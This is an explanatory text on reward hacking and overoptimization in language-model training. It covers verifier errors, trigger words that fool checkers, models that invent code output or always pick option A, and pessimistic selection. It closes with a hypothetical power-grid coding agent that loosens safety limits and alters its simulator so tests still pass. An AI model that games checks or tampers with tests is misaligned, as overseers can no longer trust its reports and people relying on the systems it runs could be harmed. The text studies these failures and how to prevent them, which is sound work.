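Random errors do relatively little harm because they weaken the reward for correctness without changing its direction. If the checker accepts wrong answers with probability $\rho^+$ and rejects correct ones with probability $\rho^-$, a correct answer's expected reward exceeds a wrong one's by

$$(1-\rho^-) - \rho^+ = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-.$$

When the checker accepts a random half of wrong answers, correct answers keep half of this advantage. A word that guarantees acceptance removes the advantage, because a wrong answer containing the word scores as high as a correct one.

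The two trigger words had such different effects because they tend to appear in different kinds of answers. Models that learned to write "Certainly" mostly put it before a normal solution, while those that learned to write "python" produced something like Python code and then made up its output. Egashira and colleagues tested other three-word phrases and found that accuracy collapsed when a phrase was common at the start of training and usually appeared in worse-than-average answers.

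The checker's initial error rate did not predict the damage. The "python" rule wrongly accepted very few answers at first. In another test, a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct number accepted fewer wrong answers than one that accepted them on both sides, but it did more harm.

Errors nobody planted can have the same effect. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which a language-model judge tended to accept generic opening phrases. After training against that judge, 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:".

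Random errors are not always harmless, however. Randomly rejecting half of OLMo3-7B's correct answers lowered its score by 13.5 points. In experiments by Lv and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi review, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed with only 30% flipped. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, so findings that random errors do little harm may not hold as well for other models.

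In *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied self-rewarding training, where a model has no answer key and treats its own most common answer as correct. They varied the amount and direction of error separately in a controlled test. They started with correct rewards on arithmetic problems, flipped some at random, and then adjusted how many errors were undeserved rewards and how many were undeserved penalties.

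Increasing the total amount of error slowed learning, lowered the final accuracy and eventually made training collapse. When the total was held constant, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than penalizing correct ones, because it trains the model to produce wrong answers, while penalizing correct answers weakens the training toward correct ones.

Rewarding the majority answer also tied the rewards to the model's own predictions, which strengthened learning when the most common answer was correct and made things worse when it was not. Suppose five of eight answers agree on the same wrong number, two are correct and one has a different error. Rewarding the majority then gives the wrong reward to seven of the eight. The more consistently the model makes a mistake, the more wrong rewards it receives, and drawing more answers only confirms the wrong majority.

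### When every reward is correct

A model can learn the wrong thing from a reward that is correct on every training example. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) trained models on 1,266 multiple-choice questions made from grade-school mathematics problems, with the correct answer always in position A. They tested the models on 135 new questions with the answer positions shuffled.

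Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, and it chose A 94% of the time. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored about 26%, compared with 67% for the same model trained on shuffled options. The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems, even though always choosing A would have earned the same reward.

The information bound can be small even when the training score is far too high. In this example, the correct answer is always in position A during training. Selecting one of the four policies that always choose the same letter uses at most $\log 4$ nats, so with 1,266 questions the bound on exploited noise is 2.3 percentage points. "Always choose A" scores 100% in training but 25% on shuffled questions, so the training score is 75 points too high. This error is systematic, even though no individual reward is wrong, because new training questions with the answer in position A would give the same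 result.

Some models could still do the mathematics. In 19% of its test answers, Qwen2.5-3B worked out the correct number and then chose a wrong option, usually A. When a language model judged the reasoning as a whole, the figure was 66%. The exact rate is uncertain because the two methods gave such different results, but both found almost no such answers from the same model after training on shuffled options.

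Another 200 training steps with shuffled options restored some models but not all. Two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A about 84% of the time on 50 questions from other subjects. The test is small, but it suggests that correcting the training data does not always undo what a model learned before the correction.

### Removing one bias can strengthen another

The obvious remedy for the reward model that overrates length is to penalize length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a public reward model with a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, and ran each setting four times.

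With the largest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%. Training without the penalty changed neither, so the penalty was the cause. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same throughout.

Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure to score well moved from length to confidence. That fits the results, because a model asked to be brief may drop its hedges, and reward models tend to favour confident answers. But the experiment does not show that the added confidence caused the loss of accuracy, which could also have occurred because shorter answers leave less room to work out a fact.

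A fixed test set can miss this kind of failure. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always tell a successful correction from one that shifts the bias or lowers true value, even if the tester knows the true value of every answer. Their proof holds the test set, reward model and correction fixed and changes only the language model to be trained. Every test score therefore stays the same, but the correction succeeds for one language model and fails for another. The result limits what testers can guarantee and does not imply that most corrections fail.

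They also re-tested a published length correction on five reward models. Over all answers in one benchmark, it cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five corrected models tended to score shorter answers higher, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one. As in Landesberg's test of a judge, the results looked much better over all answers than among answers to the same prompt, which is the comparison that matters for selection.

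The same paper shows that a developer would instead have to train or select with the corrected reward model, then measure the true quality of the new answers and any other features that might have changed, such as confidence or flattery. These measurements distinguish the possible outcomes for the features she checks, but a bias can still move to a feature she left out. None of the 30 published methods the paper surveyed came with all of this evidence, though 12 did show higher quality after optimization.

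### When systematic error is manageable

Some systematic errors do little harm. A model can learn to avoid a checker's incorrect rejections, as the formatting row of the table shows. Egashira and colleagues trained models with a checker that rejected every answer in English. Qwen3-1.7B switched to Chinese, and OLMo3-7B found a way to fool the language detector. Both models still learned the arithmetic, but later.

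Wrongly accepted answers are also harmless if the model never learns to produce more of them. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the rule that ruined the other models did not affect it. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which weak programming tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points without changing accuracy on new problems.

Making the faulty rule unreliable can also protect the model. When "python" triggered acceptance only half the time, the models did not exploit it and trained only slightly more slowly. A correct answer earned the reward every time, so it remained the better strategy.

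When the model exploits the error, the developer needs information that the checker does not provide. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this for a checker that accepts every correct answer and possibly some wrong ones. The checker gives the same marks in a world where all the accepted answers are correct as in one where some are wrong, so training proceeds identically and leaves the same records. Any alarm based on those records therefore goes off equally often in both worlds, however many more answers the checker marks. The proof allows for every possible pattern of mistakes, so someone who understands the task and reads the answers can often do better.

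A modest number of outside checks can be enough to prevent most systematic error. Moya and colleagues trained a small model to replace digits according to given rules, using a checker that tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers also audited a random quarter of the accepted answers for correctness, 95.2% of the final answers were correct, compared with 97.2% when they audited all of them.

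The method makes the wrong answers that the audit finds less likely, but it adjusts the model only in directions that don't change how fast the acceptance rate grows. Every accepted answer is either correct or wrong, so the probability lost by wrong accepted answers goes to correct ones. The task had a single obvious shortcut, so even a partial audit would find many examples of it. Rare or varied errors would probably require more checking.

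Egashira and colleagues tried the simpler approach of replacing the faulty checker with a perfect one on some training steps. Using the perfect checker on one step in ten recovered most of the accuracy lost to the milder errors, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. In most cases the models kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

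Combining several models can help if they make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues pooled several models' answers to decide which answers to reward. This did 6.2% better than the best method that relied on a single model's own judgments, and came within 3.6% of training with verified answers. But Gupta and Joshi report that in another study, nine leading language-model judges were worth only about two independent votes. By the usual formula, that implies a correlation of about 0.44 between any two judges' errors, and with that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 2.3 independent votes. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that they are right, which also limits what a penalty for uncertain scores can achieve.

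Developers can also repair a judge once they know its weaknesses. In experiments by Li and colleagues described in the survey, fine-tuning a judge on strings it had wrongly accepted prevented all eight collapses that occurred with the original judge. But a new search still found strings that the repaired judges wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

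## Scoring pessimistically to correct for selection

When some scores are noisier than others, a high score is more likely to be luck if it belongs to a noisy option. A chooser who knows how uncertain each score is can mark down the doubtful ones before she compares them. The simplest method is to take the option with the highest value of

$$\phi_i - \lambda s_i,$$

where $s_i$ is the uncertainty of option $i$'s score, such as the standard deviation of its noise, and $\lambda$ sets how cautious she is. Statisticians call this quantity a lower confidence bound, because for a large enough $\lambda$ the true value probably lies above it. In reinforcement learning the rule goes by the name of pessimism, and researchers use it when a program has to learn from a fixed set of past data.

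### The guarantee

Write $b_i = \lambda s_i$ for the margin, and suppose that every score is within its margin of the true value. Let $T$ be the option with the highest lower bound and $j$ any alternative. Then

$$\begin{aligned}\mu_j - \mu_T &\le \mu_j - (\phi_T - b_T)\\ &\le \mu_j - (\phi_j - b_j)\\ &\le 2b_j.\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because $T$ is worth at least its lower bound, the second because no option has a higher lower bound than $T$, and the third because $\phi_j$ is at least $\mu_j - b_j$. Xiao, Wu and colleagues give this proof in a footnote to *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2021) and call the result folklore.

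The bound no longer includes the margin of the chosen option. If the chooser instead takes the highest raw score, the same reasoning gives a loss of up to $b_j + b_T$, and $b_T$ tends to be large because noisy options often have the highest scores.

The proof uses no probability and makes no assumption about where the errors come from, so margins wide enough to cover systematic error would protect against it too. But the chooser would have to know how wide to make them.

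### Two hundred options

In this example, 100 options have a true value of 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another 100 have a true value of 0 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. All noise is independent and normal. The table shows the average of the highest penalized score in each group, and how often the highest penalized score overall comes from the group with a true value of 0.

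| $\lambda$ | Top of the good group | Top of the worthless group | Worthless option wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.25 | 2.51 | over 99.9% |
| 1 | 1.15 | 1.51 | 79% |
| 2 | 1.05 | 0.51 | 11% |
| 3 | 0.95 | −0.49 | 0.4% |

A penalty of one standard deviation is usually too small here, because the best of 100 noisy scores is typically about 2.5 standard deviations too high.

Pessimistic scoring also lowers the information bound, which here uses the average of $\sigma^2$ over the options the chooser picks. A choice among 200 options uses at most $\log 200$ nats, so the bound is 3.3 for the raw maximum and 0.4 for $\lambda = 3$. The actual overstatement of the winner's raw score falls from 2.5 to about 0.27.

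### How large the penalty has to be

For normal noise, the chance that a given score is off by more than $\lambda$ standard deviations is at most $e^{-\lambda^2/2}$. The chance that this happens to any of $m$ scores is then at most $m e^{-\lambda^2/2}$. Setting this equal to a tolerable failure probability $\delta$ gives the margin that Xiao and colleagues use:

$$\lambda = \sqrt{2\log(m/\delta)}.$$

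With 200 options and $\delta = 5\%$, $\lambda$ is 4.07. With 95% probability, the chooser is then guaranteed to lose at most 0.81 compared with any good option, which rules out picking from the worthless group. The proof requires all 200 errors to be within their margins at once, so a smaller penalty usually works, as the table shows.

Still, no fixed $\lambda$ is enough for every number of options. With 10,000 options in each group instead of 100, $\lambda = 2$ picks a worthless option 99.9% of the time. The largest of $m$ errors grows roughly like $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations, so the penalty has to grow at about the same rate, which is slow. For a million options and the same $\delta$, $\lambda$ is 5.8. Errors with heavier tails need a larger penalty.

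If all scores are equally uncertain, the rule subtracts the same amount from each, so the ranking does not change. In the example of ten equal options with 3 points of noise, a pessimistic chooser can report a lower score for the winner, but she still picks the same option.

### Shrinking scores towards a prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse has no $\lambda$. The chooser starts with a prior, which is the distribution of true values she expects before seeing any scores, and ranks the options by their expected true value given the scores. For a normal prior with mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $s$, and independent normal noise, that expected value is

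$$\mu_0 + \frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma_i^2}\,(\phi_i - \mu_0).$$

Noisy scores move most of the way back to the prior mean, while precise ones hardly move. In the example, a normal prior with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, matching the true values, shrinks the best score in the good group from 1.25 to 1.22 and the best score in the worthless group from 2.51 to 0.90. A worthless option now has the highest adjusted score less than 1% of the time.

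If the prior is right, the winner's shrunken score does not overstate its true value on average, no matter how many options it was chosen from. But a lower confidence bound is usually well below the true value, even after selection.

Shrinkage and a lower confidence bound can also choose differently. If the noisy options are worth 1 and the precise ones are worth 0, a lower confidence bound with $\lambda = 4.07$ picks a worthless option 84% of the time. The guarantee still holds, but it is useless here because twice the margin of a good option is now 8.1, while the options differ in value by only 1. Shrinkage with the same prior as before almost always picks a good option.

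But shrinkage depends on the prior. If the chooser in the original example thought true values had a standard deviation of 5 instead of 0.5, she would shrink the noisy scores by only 4% and pick a worthless option nearly every time.

Hu and Tang derive a Bayes rule of this kind for loops in which a language model rewrites its own instructions. Suppose the average proposed change lowers accuracy by $h$ points, the true effects have a standard deviation of $s$, and a measured gain has independent noise with a standard deviation of $e$. A change is then worth adopting only if its measured gain exceeds

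$$\frac{h\,e^2}{s^2}.$$

With $h = 3$, $s = 5$ and typical noise for their tasks, the threshold is 7.5 points on 16 test items and 0.5 points on 256. A lower confidence bound at the usual 5% level would require gains of about 13 and 3 points respectively, regardless of whether most changes were harmful or helpful.

Hu and Tang's full rule also accounts for an incumbent whose lucky score makes every candidate in a round look worse. To do this, it shrinks the round's average more than it shrinks each candidate's lead over that average.

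Shrinkage corrected the scores well. With 16 items, the winners' measured lead over other candidates in the same round was 5.0 points too high on average. Shrinking the lead by an amount estimated from the loop's own records brought the average to within 0.6 points of the true value, but estimates from a single run were imprecise.

The Bayesian rule did not help decide which changes to keep. Its worst result was on grade-school mathematics, where its prior came from a single pilot run and it ended 5.7 points below the simple rule of keeping whatever scored better. A conventional significance test, which is closer to a lower confidence bound, did worse on question classification because it rejected too many real improvements. It ended 7.4 points below the simple rule for the smaller model and 12.3 below for the larger one.

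### Pessimism is not the only defensible rule

Xiao and colleagues ask whether there is any theoretical reason to prefer pessimism. They consider every rule that adds $\alpha/\sqrt{n_i}$ to each option's average score and picks the highest total, where $n_i$ is the number of observations of that option. A negative $\alpha$ is pessimistic, zero picks the highest average, and a positive $\alpha$ is optimistic, since it favours options with little data.

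For $k$ options, they prove that any $\alpha$ between plus and minus the confidence margin limits the expected loss to

$$12\sqrt{\frac{\log(k/\delta)}{\min_i n_i}},$$

for a suitable $\delta$. They also prove that no rule whatsoever can guarantee a loss smaller than a constant times $1/\sqrt{\min_i n_i}$. Apart from a logarithmic factor, then, optimists and pessimists have the same worst case, and it is the best one possible. In the hardest cases the outcome turns on the option with the fewest observations, and adjusting its score cannot supply the missing data.

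No rule comes close to the best in every situation. For each rule, Xiao and colleagues construct a case where its loss is arbitrarily many times larger than that of another rule with a good worst case.

The argument for pessimism is that it does well under a much weaker condition than optimism does. Pessimism does well if at least one good option has many observations, as the $2b_j$ guarantee shows. Optimism does well if there is a good option and all the worse ones have many observations. If five of ten options, chosen at random, are well measured, Xiao and colleagues' upper limit on the loss is lower for pessimism than for optimism in at least 251 of the 252 possible choices of those five. With only two options, the rules are about equally good. In simulations, the share of cases in which pessimism did best approached 100% as the number of options grew.

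These conditions often hold when we choose among a language model's answers. A reward model's scores are most reliable for ordinary answers, so scoring pessimistically loses little if some ordinary answers are good, but it can lose a lot if only unusual ones are.

### Disagreement between reward models

A reward model gives each answer a single score, with no indication of how uncertain that score is. In 2023, two groups tried to estimate the uncertainty by training several reward models and measuring how much their scores differed.

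Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used the design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model standing in for human judgment. They trained five smaller models on the same labels with different random seeds. Their first rule selected by the average of the five scores, their second by the lowest score, and their third by the average minus a multiple of the variance among the scores. The third rule is close to a lower confidence bound, which subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation instead.

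With up to 12,500 samples per prompt, neither cautious rule led to the decline in true value that can occur with plain best-of-n. The plain average did lead to a decline when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With those wrong labels, the ensembles' final results were up to about 75% better than the average for a single model. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline, and adding a small KL penalty stopped it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times larger, which also lowered performance.

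These ensembles did not measure noise as defined here, because all five models learned from the same labels. In the earlier example, annotators happened to choose bullet points 59 times out of 100. Five models that fit those choices would each add 0.36 to answers with bullet points, so they would agree perfectly, even though fresh labels would probably have given a different bonus.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less hopeful conclusion using human labels. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models by fine-tuning each of five separately pretrained language models in five separate runs. All 25 were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time.

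This diversity made ensembles useful. When a single reward model chose summaries by best-of-n, a larger reward model scored the chosen summary above one from the starting model 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and to 90% for those whose members also differed in pretraining. Both ensembles used a plain average, and subtracting the standard deviation generally made little difference, so most of the benefit came from averaging rather than pessimism. The larger reward model was trained on the same labels, so it may have shared some errors with the ensembles. Evaluation by a separate language model also favoured the ensembles, but showed more cases in which further training made the answers worse.

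Reinforcement learning then exploited errors that every member of the ensemble shared. In the human comparisons for a chat assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, and became shorter, with fewer numbers, when it was for factual accuracy.

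Disagreement between models is a poor guide to the errors they share. Suppose each of five models has an error with a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.9. The models' scores will typically have a standard deviation of only 0.32 around their average, but the error of that average has a standard deviation of 0.96. A margin of twice the disagreement would be too small about half the time. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the problem is worst for answers far from the training data, where all the models may extrapolate in the same wrong way.

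Ensembles also require a lot of computation, and much of the later work tried to reduce it. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews several approaches, including using one shared network with several output layers and averaging the parameters of several reward models into one. Averaging leaves only one model, so there is no disagreement to subtract. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) instead seeks an uncertainty estimate that developers can add to a single finished reward model.

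### Limiting how much likelier an answer can become

The inference-time pessimism of Huang and colleagues needs no uncertainty estimate for individual answers. It relies on the reward model being accurate on average over the reference distribution, with root-mean-square error $e$. For a distribution $\pi$ of selected answers with coverage coefficient $C$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbf{E}_\pi|\text{error}| \;\le\; e\sqrt{C}.$$

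A penalty on $C$ is therefore a penalty on the error that selection could exploit. Huang and colleagues maximize the expected proxy score minus $\beta$ times the chi-squared divergence, which they define as $(C-1)/2$. The solution multiplies the reference probability of an answer with score $\phi$ by

$$\max\Bigl(0,\ \frac{\phi-c}{\beta}\Bigr),$$

where the cutoff $c$ makes the probabilities add up to one.

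The procedure samples from this distribution by estimating the cutoff from $N$ answers and then accepting or rejecting answers one by one. Jain and colleagues' PrivITP does the same but adds noise.

For scores between 0 and $R$, the multiplier never exceeds $1 + R/\beta$. In the earlier example, the reward model gave its top score of 1 to one worthless answer in 1,000, and the best of 1,000 samples was worthless 63% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, no answer can become more than 11 times as likely, so the ideal form of the pessimistic rule would return a worthless answer at most 1.1% of the time, however many samples it drew.

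Huang and colleagues' bound on the expected loss relative to a target distribution has the same three terms as Jain and colleagues' bound for private best-of-n, with $\beta$ in place of the noise scale. The best $\beta$ is therefore again $e/\sqrt{C}$, where $C$ is now the target's coverage coefficient. The guarantee holds for every sufficiently large $N$. Accuracy can still decline as $N$ grows if it starts above the guaranteed level, but it can't fall below that level.

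A KL penalty is less suitable for this kind of sampling because its multiplier grows exponentially with the score. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the KL version can require on the order of $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) samples, while the chi-squared version needs about ten times a logarithmic factor.

In tests with the language model Phi-3-Mini and 8,192 samples, the pessimistic rule scored higher on average than plain best-of-n in eight of twelve combinations of task and reward model. With the weakest reward model, OASST, plain best-of-n lowered accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 5.6% of its original level, while the pessimistic rule raised it by 0.9%. But Huang and colleagues report results for the best $\beta$ in each combination, and many of the differences were not statistically significant. They suspect this is partly due to the tasks, because a well-chosen $n$ already makes best-of-n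 close to optimal when answers are simply right or wrong.

### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, April 2026) returns to penalizing individual answers. The technique called "curiosity" rewards a learning program for reaching situations its predictions get wrong. This method does the reverse and penalizes an answer when the prediction is poor.

The researchers have the language model answer a set of training questions, then train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on these typical answers, which need no labels. The small network should predict well for answers like those it trained on and badly for others, so they use its squared error to measure how unfamiliar an answer is. They put this error and the reward-model score on the same scale, then subtract a multiple of the error from the score.

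They tested the method on answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, scored by OASST. The small network was trained only on answers to grade-school mathematics questions (GSM8K), but the tests also covered harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). The table shows the percentage of correct answers at 512 samples, with the best result at any number of samples in parentheses.

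| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5 (79.3) | 8.5 (11.5) | 1.7 (17.3) |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 (81.3) | 11.9 (13.6) | 22.1 (22.9) |
| Both | 81.1 (82.6) | 10.1 (12.3) | 11.0 (18.5) |

On GSM8K at 512 samples, the penalty improved accuracy by 9.6 percentage points. The paper's headline gain of 15.5% is relative, and it compares the combined method's best result with the reward model's result at 512 samples. The combined method's best result is only 3.3 points above the reward model's best, so a developer who already knew the right number of samples would gain much less.

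The penalty alone did nearly as well as the combination on GSM8K and better on the other two tasks. On BigBench-Hard it was twice as accurate as the combination. The reward model's accuracy there fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7% as the number of samples grew, so any weight on its scores pulled the choice towards wrong answers, and the penalty only partly offset this. The researchers explain that, on problems unlike its training data, the reward model favours answers that look good but are wrong, while the penalty favours answers with a familiar form.

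Much of that familiar form may be the answer format. The GSM8K prompt included an instruction to put the final number after four hash signs. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer without the hash signs first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. In another, the penalty moved a correct, properly formatted answer from 976th to first. The researchers say that most answers to easier problems contain the right number, and that the penalty at least removes those in the wrong format.

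The format could also explain part of the result on BigBench-Hard. Many of its questions offer only a few possible answers, so 1.7% is well below what guessing would achieve. The automatic marking probably could not read the format of many of the selected answers. A comparison with a simple format filter would show how much the penalty improves on filtering alone, but the paper does not include one.

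The penalty seems to depend on what the reward model has learned. When the small network predicted the activations of a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model's, the best accuracy on GSM8K at 512 samples was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% in the same test. Larger predictors had about half the error of the small ones but selected slightly worse answers, probably because they also predicted unfamiliar answers well. The squared error is therefore a useful warning sign, but it isn't the kind of margin the three-line proof requires.

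The paper's theorem avoids this gap by assumption. In its model, answers are points in a space with familiar and unfamiliar directions. The reward model is exactly right along the familiar directions, and the true value does not depend on the unfamiliar ones. Plain best-of-n then falls further behind the best available answer as the number of samples grows, while the shortfall of the penalized rule stays bounded. The theorem therefore does not cover cases where an unfamiliar feature makes an answer better.

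### Unfamiliar answers can be right

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured how closely unfamiliarity and error are related. They counted an answer as familiar if every token in it was a possible continuation according to a model of the reward model's training data. The reward model agreed with a larger model that stood in for the truth on how to rank 75.9% of pairs of familiar answers, but only 58.1% of pairs of unfamiliar ones.

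Unfamiliar answers are riskier, but the reward model still ranks them better than chance, and it gets almost a quarter of the familiar pairs wrong. A penalty for unfamiliarity doesn't correct the mistakes on familiar pairs. For example, if long answers are common in the training data and the reward model overrates length, the penalty won't correct their inflated scores. Ensemble members that share this bias will also agree on those scores, so penalizing disagreement won't correct them either.

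Dai and colleagues also object that KL penalties and ensembles change the scores of familiar answers, which can lead training away from the best of them. Their method assigns the lowest possible value to unfamiliar continuations and doesn't change the values of the rest. They prove that it converges to the best policy that uses only familiar continuations, which may be worse than the best policy overall.

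Pessimism reduces performance most when good answers are rare. Suppose one answer in 10,000 solves a hard problem and the reward model recognizes solutions perfectly. The best of 10,000 samples is a solution 63% of the time. Inference-time pessimism with $\beta = 0.1$ can make a solution at most 11 times as likely, so it would return one about 0.1% of the time. A developer could safely use a much smaller $\beta$ here, but only if she knew how accurate the reward model was on such rare answers.

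## Whether optimization can safely exceed the information in human feedback

Each human comparison answers a yes-or-no question and so carries at most one bit, which limits 10,000 comparisons to 10,000 bits. Training can produce a much larger total KL divergence from a language model's reference distribution. At 5 nats per response, the total over 10,000 responses is about 72,000 bits. The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that most of the optimization exploits errors.

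### Three quantities measured in bits

Information about preferences is what the feedback reveals about which answers people really prefer. Suppose either answer in a pair is equally likely to be the better one, and a random quarter of the labels are wrong. Before the label arrives, the developer has one bit of uncertainty. Afterwards she still has

$$0.75\log_2\frac{1}{0.75} + 0.25\log_2\frac{1}{0.25} = 0.81 \text{ bits}.$$

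Each label therefore supplies 0.19 bits about preferences, and 10,000 labels supply at most about 1,900.

Absorbed noise is the mutual information between the trained policy and the labels when the true preferences are fixed. It is Russo and Zou's information usage with labels in place of scores. The other 0.81 bits of each label depend only on whether the annotator made a mistake, so 10,000 labels contain about 8,100 bits of noise. Noise can reach the policy only through the labels, so by the data-processing inequality no policy can absorb more than this, however long it trains. If the error rate is unknown, a policy still cannot absorb more than one bit of noise per label.

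The KL divergence from the reference distribution has no such limit. It equals the absorbed noise plus the divergence of the average policy from the reference, which can be large even when the policy doesn't depend on the labels. Suppose the reference model answers in French one time in a million, and the developer decided before collecting any feedback that her model should always answer in French. The divergence is then about 20 bits per response, or 200,000 bits over 10,000 responses, but the policy absorbs no noise.

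The KL divergence can exceed the information in the feedback by any amount without further exploiting the feedback's noise. But the limit on absorbed noise is too loose to guarantee much. Suppose the developer scores a policy by how often it gives the preferred answer the higher probability, over $N$ independent comparisons. As with any test scored right or wrong, if the policy absorbs $I$ nats from the labels, its score overstates its accuracy on new comparisons by at most $\sqrt{I/2N}$. At one bit per label, this bound is 59 percentage points for any $N$, so a policy that agrees with every training label could do no better than chance on new ones. The bound already allows this at 0.72 bits per label. Guaranteeing an overstatement of at most 5 points would limit the policy to absorbing 72 bits from 10,000 comparisons.

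### What a few bits can unlock

A related conjecture is that observing one more bit lets a system perform at most one more bit of optimization. In the precise version, the system receives a random goal, observes something about its environment and then acts. Its optimization is the number of bits of information that the outcome gives about the goal.

The conjecture holds in the simplest case, where the outcome is 0 if the system's action matches a random bit and 1 otherwise. A system that can't see the bit has no influence on the outcome. Observing that one bit gives the system full control, which amounts to one bit of optimization.

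A counterexample to the general claim is a channel that can transmit a million bits, but only if the message starts with the right 50-bit password. A system that has to guess the password succeeds with probability $2^{-50}$, so on average it controls about a billionth of a bit. If it knows the password, it controls a million bits. Even a single observed bit can make a large difference. If a machine accepts either only even or only odd million-bit numbers, with equal chances, knowing which kind it accepts roughly doubles what the system can transmit, from half a million bits to a million.

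A password is so powerful only because someone has already built the lock and the channel behind it. Pretraining does something similar for a language model. If a pretrained model already behaves like a good assistant one time in a thousand, ten bits are enough to pick out that behaviour, however complicated it is.

The password is also a fact about the environment, not the goal. The system in the example already had a million-bit goal, and the password let it act on that goal. By the data-processing inequality, the outcome can't contain more information about people's preferences than the system has learned. A few bits of feedback can therefore enable a lot of optimization without determining most of its direction.

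### A backflip from 900 comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with only a little human feedback. A person watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the clip that was closer to a backflip. A reward model learned from these choices while the robot trained against it. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of the evaluator's time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) puts the feedback at about 900 bits and the robot's simulated experience at about 70 hours.

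The reward model allowed for a 10% chance that the evaluator answered at random, which makes 5% of the labels wrong. At that rate, 900 comparisons supply at most about 640 bits about which clip was better. Nobody reported the KL divergence between the trained robot and an untrained one, but it was probably much larger. The robot has three joints, and if training made each joint's movement only one bit more specific at each step, the divergence over 1,000 steps would be 3,000 bits.

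This worked partly because a backflip takes little information to specify. The researchers also wrote a six-line reward function by hand, and it produced a backflip too, though a less elegant one. Most of what the robot had to learn was how to move its body, which it could learn from the simulator.

More feedback does not help if it rewards the wrong thing. In another task, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the image that made depth easier to judge. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reports a similar problem with text. The researchers collected 60,000 labels for summarization and asked the labelers to check only accuracy. The labelers preferred sentences copied whole from the source, so the model learned to copy. Those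 labels could carry more than 60 times as much information as the backflip comparisons, but some of that information reflected a preference the researchers did not share.

### How much information a safe objective needs

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study what happens when a very capable agent pursues a fixed objective in a complex environment. In their model, each possible outcome has a true value between −1 and 1, and the designer gives the agent a proxy score for every outcome. The agent learns exactly how its environment works, then chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score. Marklund et al. call the objective consequentialist because the proxy depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

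The mutual information between the true values $r^*$ and the proxy $\hat r$ measures how much the proxy reveals about the designer's preferences. If she conveys her preferences in a message of $k$ bits, the mutual information is at most $k$. The designer needs enough of this information, whereas the information about noise in the bound on overstatement was a danger.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines:

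- **Contemporary value** is the expected true value of the best policy that someone could choose without any information about the environment or people's preferences. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and does little harm.
- **Primordial value** is the best expected true value that a fully capable agent can achieve with a proxy that contains no information about preferences. Such an agent might rearrange the world into something of no use to people.

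The argument assumes that contemporary value is much higher than primordial value and places a safety threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two. Performance is catastrophic if the expected true value falls below $V^\dagger$. The gap between contemporary and primordial value is an assumption about the world that the theorem does not prove.

Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software of a power grid. Its proxy score is based on the number of outages and on simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes the tests. The danger comes from the agent's competence, since an agent that took random actions would probably not get a single change accepted.

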